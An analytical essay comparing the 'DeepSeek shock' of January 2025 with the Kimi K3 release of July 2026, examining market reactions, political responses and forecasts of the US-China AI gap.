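The American investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. On 27 January, investors sold technology shares from Tokyo to New York, as Carew, Cooper and Banerjee reported in *China's DeepSeek prompts global sell-off in AI-linked stocks*.

People were already calling this an overreaction by the end of that week. *DeepSeek: Making Sense of the Reaction—and Overreaction* (2025) collected the views of experts at the Council on Foreign Relations. One of them, Rush Doshi, described two camps. The "downplayers" thought DeepSeek had secretly used more chips than it could admit, and concluded that export controls still mattered. The "hypers" thought it had shown that a lab could cope with few chips, and that the controls were therefore a mistake.

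In RUSI's *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, Huw Roberts found few real parallels with the 1957 Sputnik launch. He wrote that Western companies already knew many of DeepSeek's techniques and could combine its published improvements with far more compute. He thought China was unlikely to overtake the US in the medium term, which has been right so far, but warned that it is foolish to write China off.

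Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is the best-known critic of the alarm. In February 2025, he called DeepSeek's reported cost "exaggerated and a little bit misleading" (quoted in Sun and Mackenzie, *Google AI chief says DeepSeek's cost claims are 'exaggerated'*, 2025). He went further in a Bloomberg interview at Davos in January 2026, calling the response to DeepSeek "a massive overreaction in the West" (quoted in Stellar Moments, *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age*, 2026).

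In the same interview, though, Hassabis put the best Chinese companies perhaps six months behind, and singled out ByteDance as the most capable. A few days earlier, he had told CNBC that they might be only "a matter of months" behind, closer than people had expected a year or two before (Gülen, 2026). Someone could quote him that week as either a sceptic or an alarmist, but his position was that Chinese labs caught up quickly and hadn't yet shown they could go beyond the frontier. He competes with them, so his claim that DeepSeek relied on Western models' outputs needs better evidence than his word.

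Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* had similarly estimated in May 2025 that Chinese models were three to six months behind. The alarm had therefore faded while estimates of the gap stayed well below Porat's.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026, months earlier than Amodei had expected. Gordon (2026), in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, reports that Elon Musk had suggested a Chinese model this close to the best American ones might come by the first quarter of 2027.

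The first reports left out some caveats. Gordon wrote that one benchmark from Arena ranked K3 as the best model available. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) specified that this ranking covered only front-end coding, the work of building the parts of a website that users see. On Arena's broader text ranking, K3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 also wasn't especially cheap. At $15 per million output tokens, it cost less than a third as much as Fable 5 but about 17 times as much as DeepSeek V4.

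Moonshot acknowledged a "noticeable gap in user experience" compared with Fable 5 and Sol. Ji and Pedone quoted this caveat in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. It spread less widely than the rankings, much as DeepSeek's list of excluded costs had in 2025.

| | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the lab released | Open weights and a free app | Paid access, with the weights promised for 27 July |
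| What specialists knew | DeepSeek's methods, prices and V3 | Earlier Kimi models, which American developers already used |
| Markets | Nvidia fell 17% in a day | Nvidia fell about 1% by early afternoon the next day, TSMC 7% and Z.ai almost 30% |
| American officials | Trump called it a wake-up call | Advisers blamed regulation, then accused Moonshot of copying |
| Three months later | Congress was accusing DeepSeek of copying and military ties | US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying, and Moonshot was about to release K3.1 Pro |

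The two shocks hit different companies. In January 2025, chip and power companies took most of the losses, while some Chinese technology shares rose, according to Dataconomy's *China's 20x cheaper AI just triggered a tech stock meltdown* (2025). In 2026, shares in Moonshot's Chinese competitor Z.ai fell much further than Nvidia's, which suggests that investors were also worried about competition between model makers.

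K3 also explains less of the 2026 fall than the headlines implied. Leon and Stamm's *US stocks plunge as concerns of 'DeepSeek 2.0' hit chipmakers* reported that an index of chip companies fell 3.9% on 17 July and entered a bear market, usually defined as a drop of 20% from a peak, so the index must already have been down about 17% before that day. The Next Web's *A Chinese open-source model just triggered another AI selloff* listed other causes, including the Iran war, fears about interest rates and disappointing earnings. TSMC's earnings are an odd example, though, because its quarterly operating profit had jumped by 77%.

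Two weeks later, Axios' *Investors cool on red-hot chip stocks* (2026) added Alphabet's heavy spending and signs that memory chips might be less scarce than investors had thought. South Korea's main index had lost 34% in 25 trading days, starting about three weeks before K3 came out.

American officials drew opposite lessons from K3. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, called the model "concerning" and blamed limits on data centres and pressure for government approval of new models. Nusca's *What will the White House do about China's new open weight AI* (2026) reported that he also attacked American labs' safeguards that weekend. On 22 July, Kratsios instead accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable through "a sophisticated internal platform" (Washington Examiner's *White House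 accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*). Trump also threatened to restrict Chinese models, DW reported.

China's commerce ministry rejected the charge and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to the introduction to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

Chow reported that the US lead had "seemingly" shrunk to weeks after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. He disclosed that Alibaba owns his newspaper, the *South China Morning Post*. The joint British and American test, which came out the day after Kratsios's accusation, found K3 well behind the best US models at hacking, so talk of so short a lead was too broad.

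### Why opinion swings

**Product launches.** The cost of DeepSeek's V3 got little attention until R1 and the company's free app gave people something to try. Launches also affect the measured gap, which grows between Chinese releases, so opinion could swing between "weeks" and "many months" even if the labs stayed the same distance apart. But a launch alone isn't enough to cause alarm. Markets reacted less to DeepSeek V4, a major release in April 2026, than they had to R1.

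When many investors own the same expensive shares, a modest piece of news can make them all sell. This fits the July 2026 fall in share prices well, which one analyst quoted by Leon and Stamm called a "crowded trader coming unstuck". It helps explain how far prices moved, but not why Amodei and Musk misjudged the date.

**Policy advocates.** In June, Sacks had told Fox Business that the US was "only six to nine months ahead" and warned against overregulation (Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). K3 seemed to shrink that lead, but his advice stayed the same. Others also found support for their own positions. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy, The Next Web reported, and lobbyists urged Washington to treat open models as a security threat, according to TechCentral.ie's *US v China* (2026). American labs can benefit from calm, since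 they want customers to believe that their models are worth the higher price. Advocates prolong the alarm and choose its focus, but they didn't create either shock, because the models were real and unexpectedly good.

Gul (2026) argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that dozens of Chinese companies can build competitive models, so even experienced observers are often surprised. Someone who watched only DeepSeek after R1 would have missed the rise of Moonshot and Zhipu. Keeping up is hard even for Gul, whose article dates the food-delivery company Meituan's entry to June 2026, when it released LongCat 2.0. Meituan had published its first LongCat model in 2025.

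But this can't explain every mistake. Five months before K3, Anthropic had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude, so Amodei knew about the lab. He seems to have misjudged its speed.

### The next forecast: a widening gap

By late November 2026, commentators were predicting that China would fall further behind. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months. In *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, Parekh (2026) used the same figure, up from a range of three to six months. He argued that Washington and the American labs were cutting off smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation all at once.

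Some early evidence supports this. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, and Alibaba expected its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith estimated that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. He credited export controls for much of this gap. But Chinese labs were already short of chips before K3, so a growing hardware gap won't necessarily make their models fall further behind.

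Whether nine months would be a wider gap depends on the measure. CAISI already put DeepSeek V4 eight months behind in May. On the index Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind in early December, so nine months would be about three times that gap.

A fair test of the forecast would use one index and measure how far behind each new Chinese model is on the day it is released. K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind when it went on sale. The forecast would be right if the best Chinese models released in the second half of 2027 were around nine months behind at launch and private tests also showed a larger gap than before. It would be wrong if one of those models came within two or three months. Strong models in early 2027 would prove little, because labs may have trained them before losing access to rented chips.

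The forecast also assumes that Washington enforces its rules. Rhodium Group thinks an outcome between strict enforcement and a deal with China is more likely than either. If the US relaxed its controls, a steady gap wouldn't show that the controls had failed.

A wider gap wouldn't by itself show that chips were the cause, since American labs might have sped up. Meituan is a useful comparison because it says it trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. If companies like Meituan kept pace while those that had rented Nvidia chips abroad fell behind, the new restrictions would be the most likely explanation.
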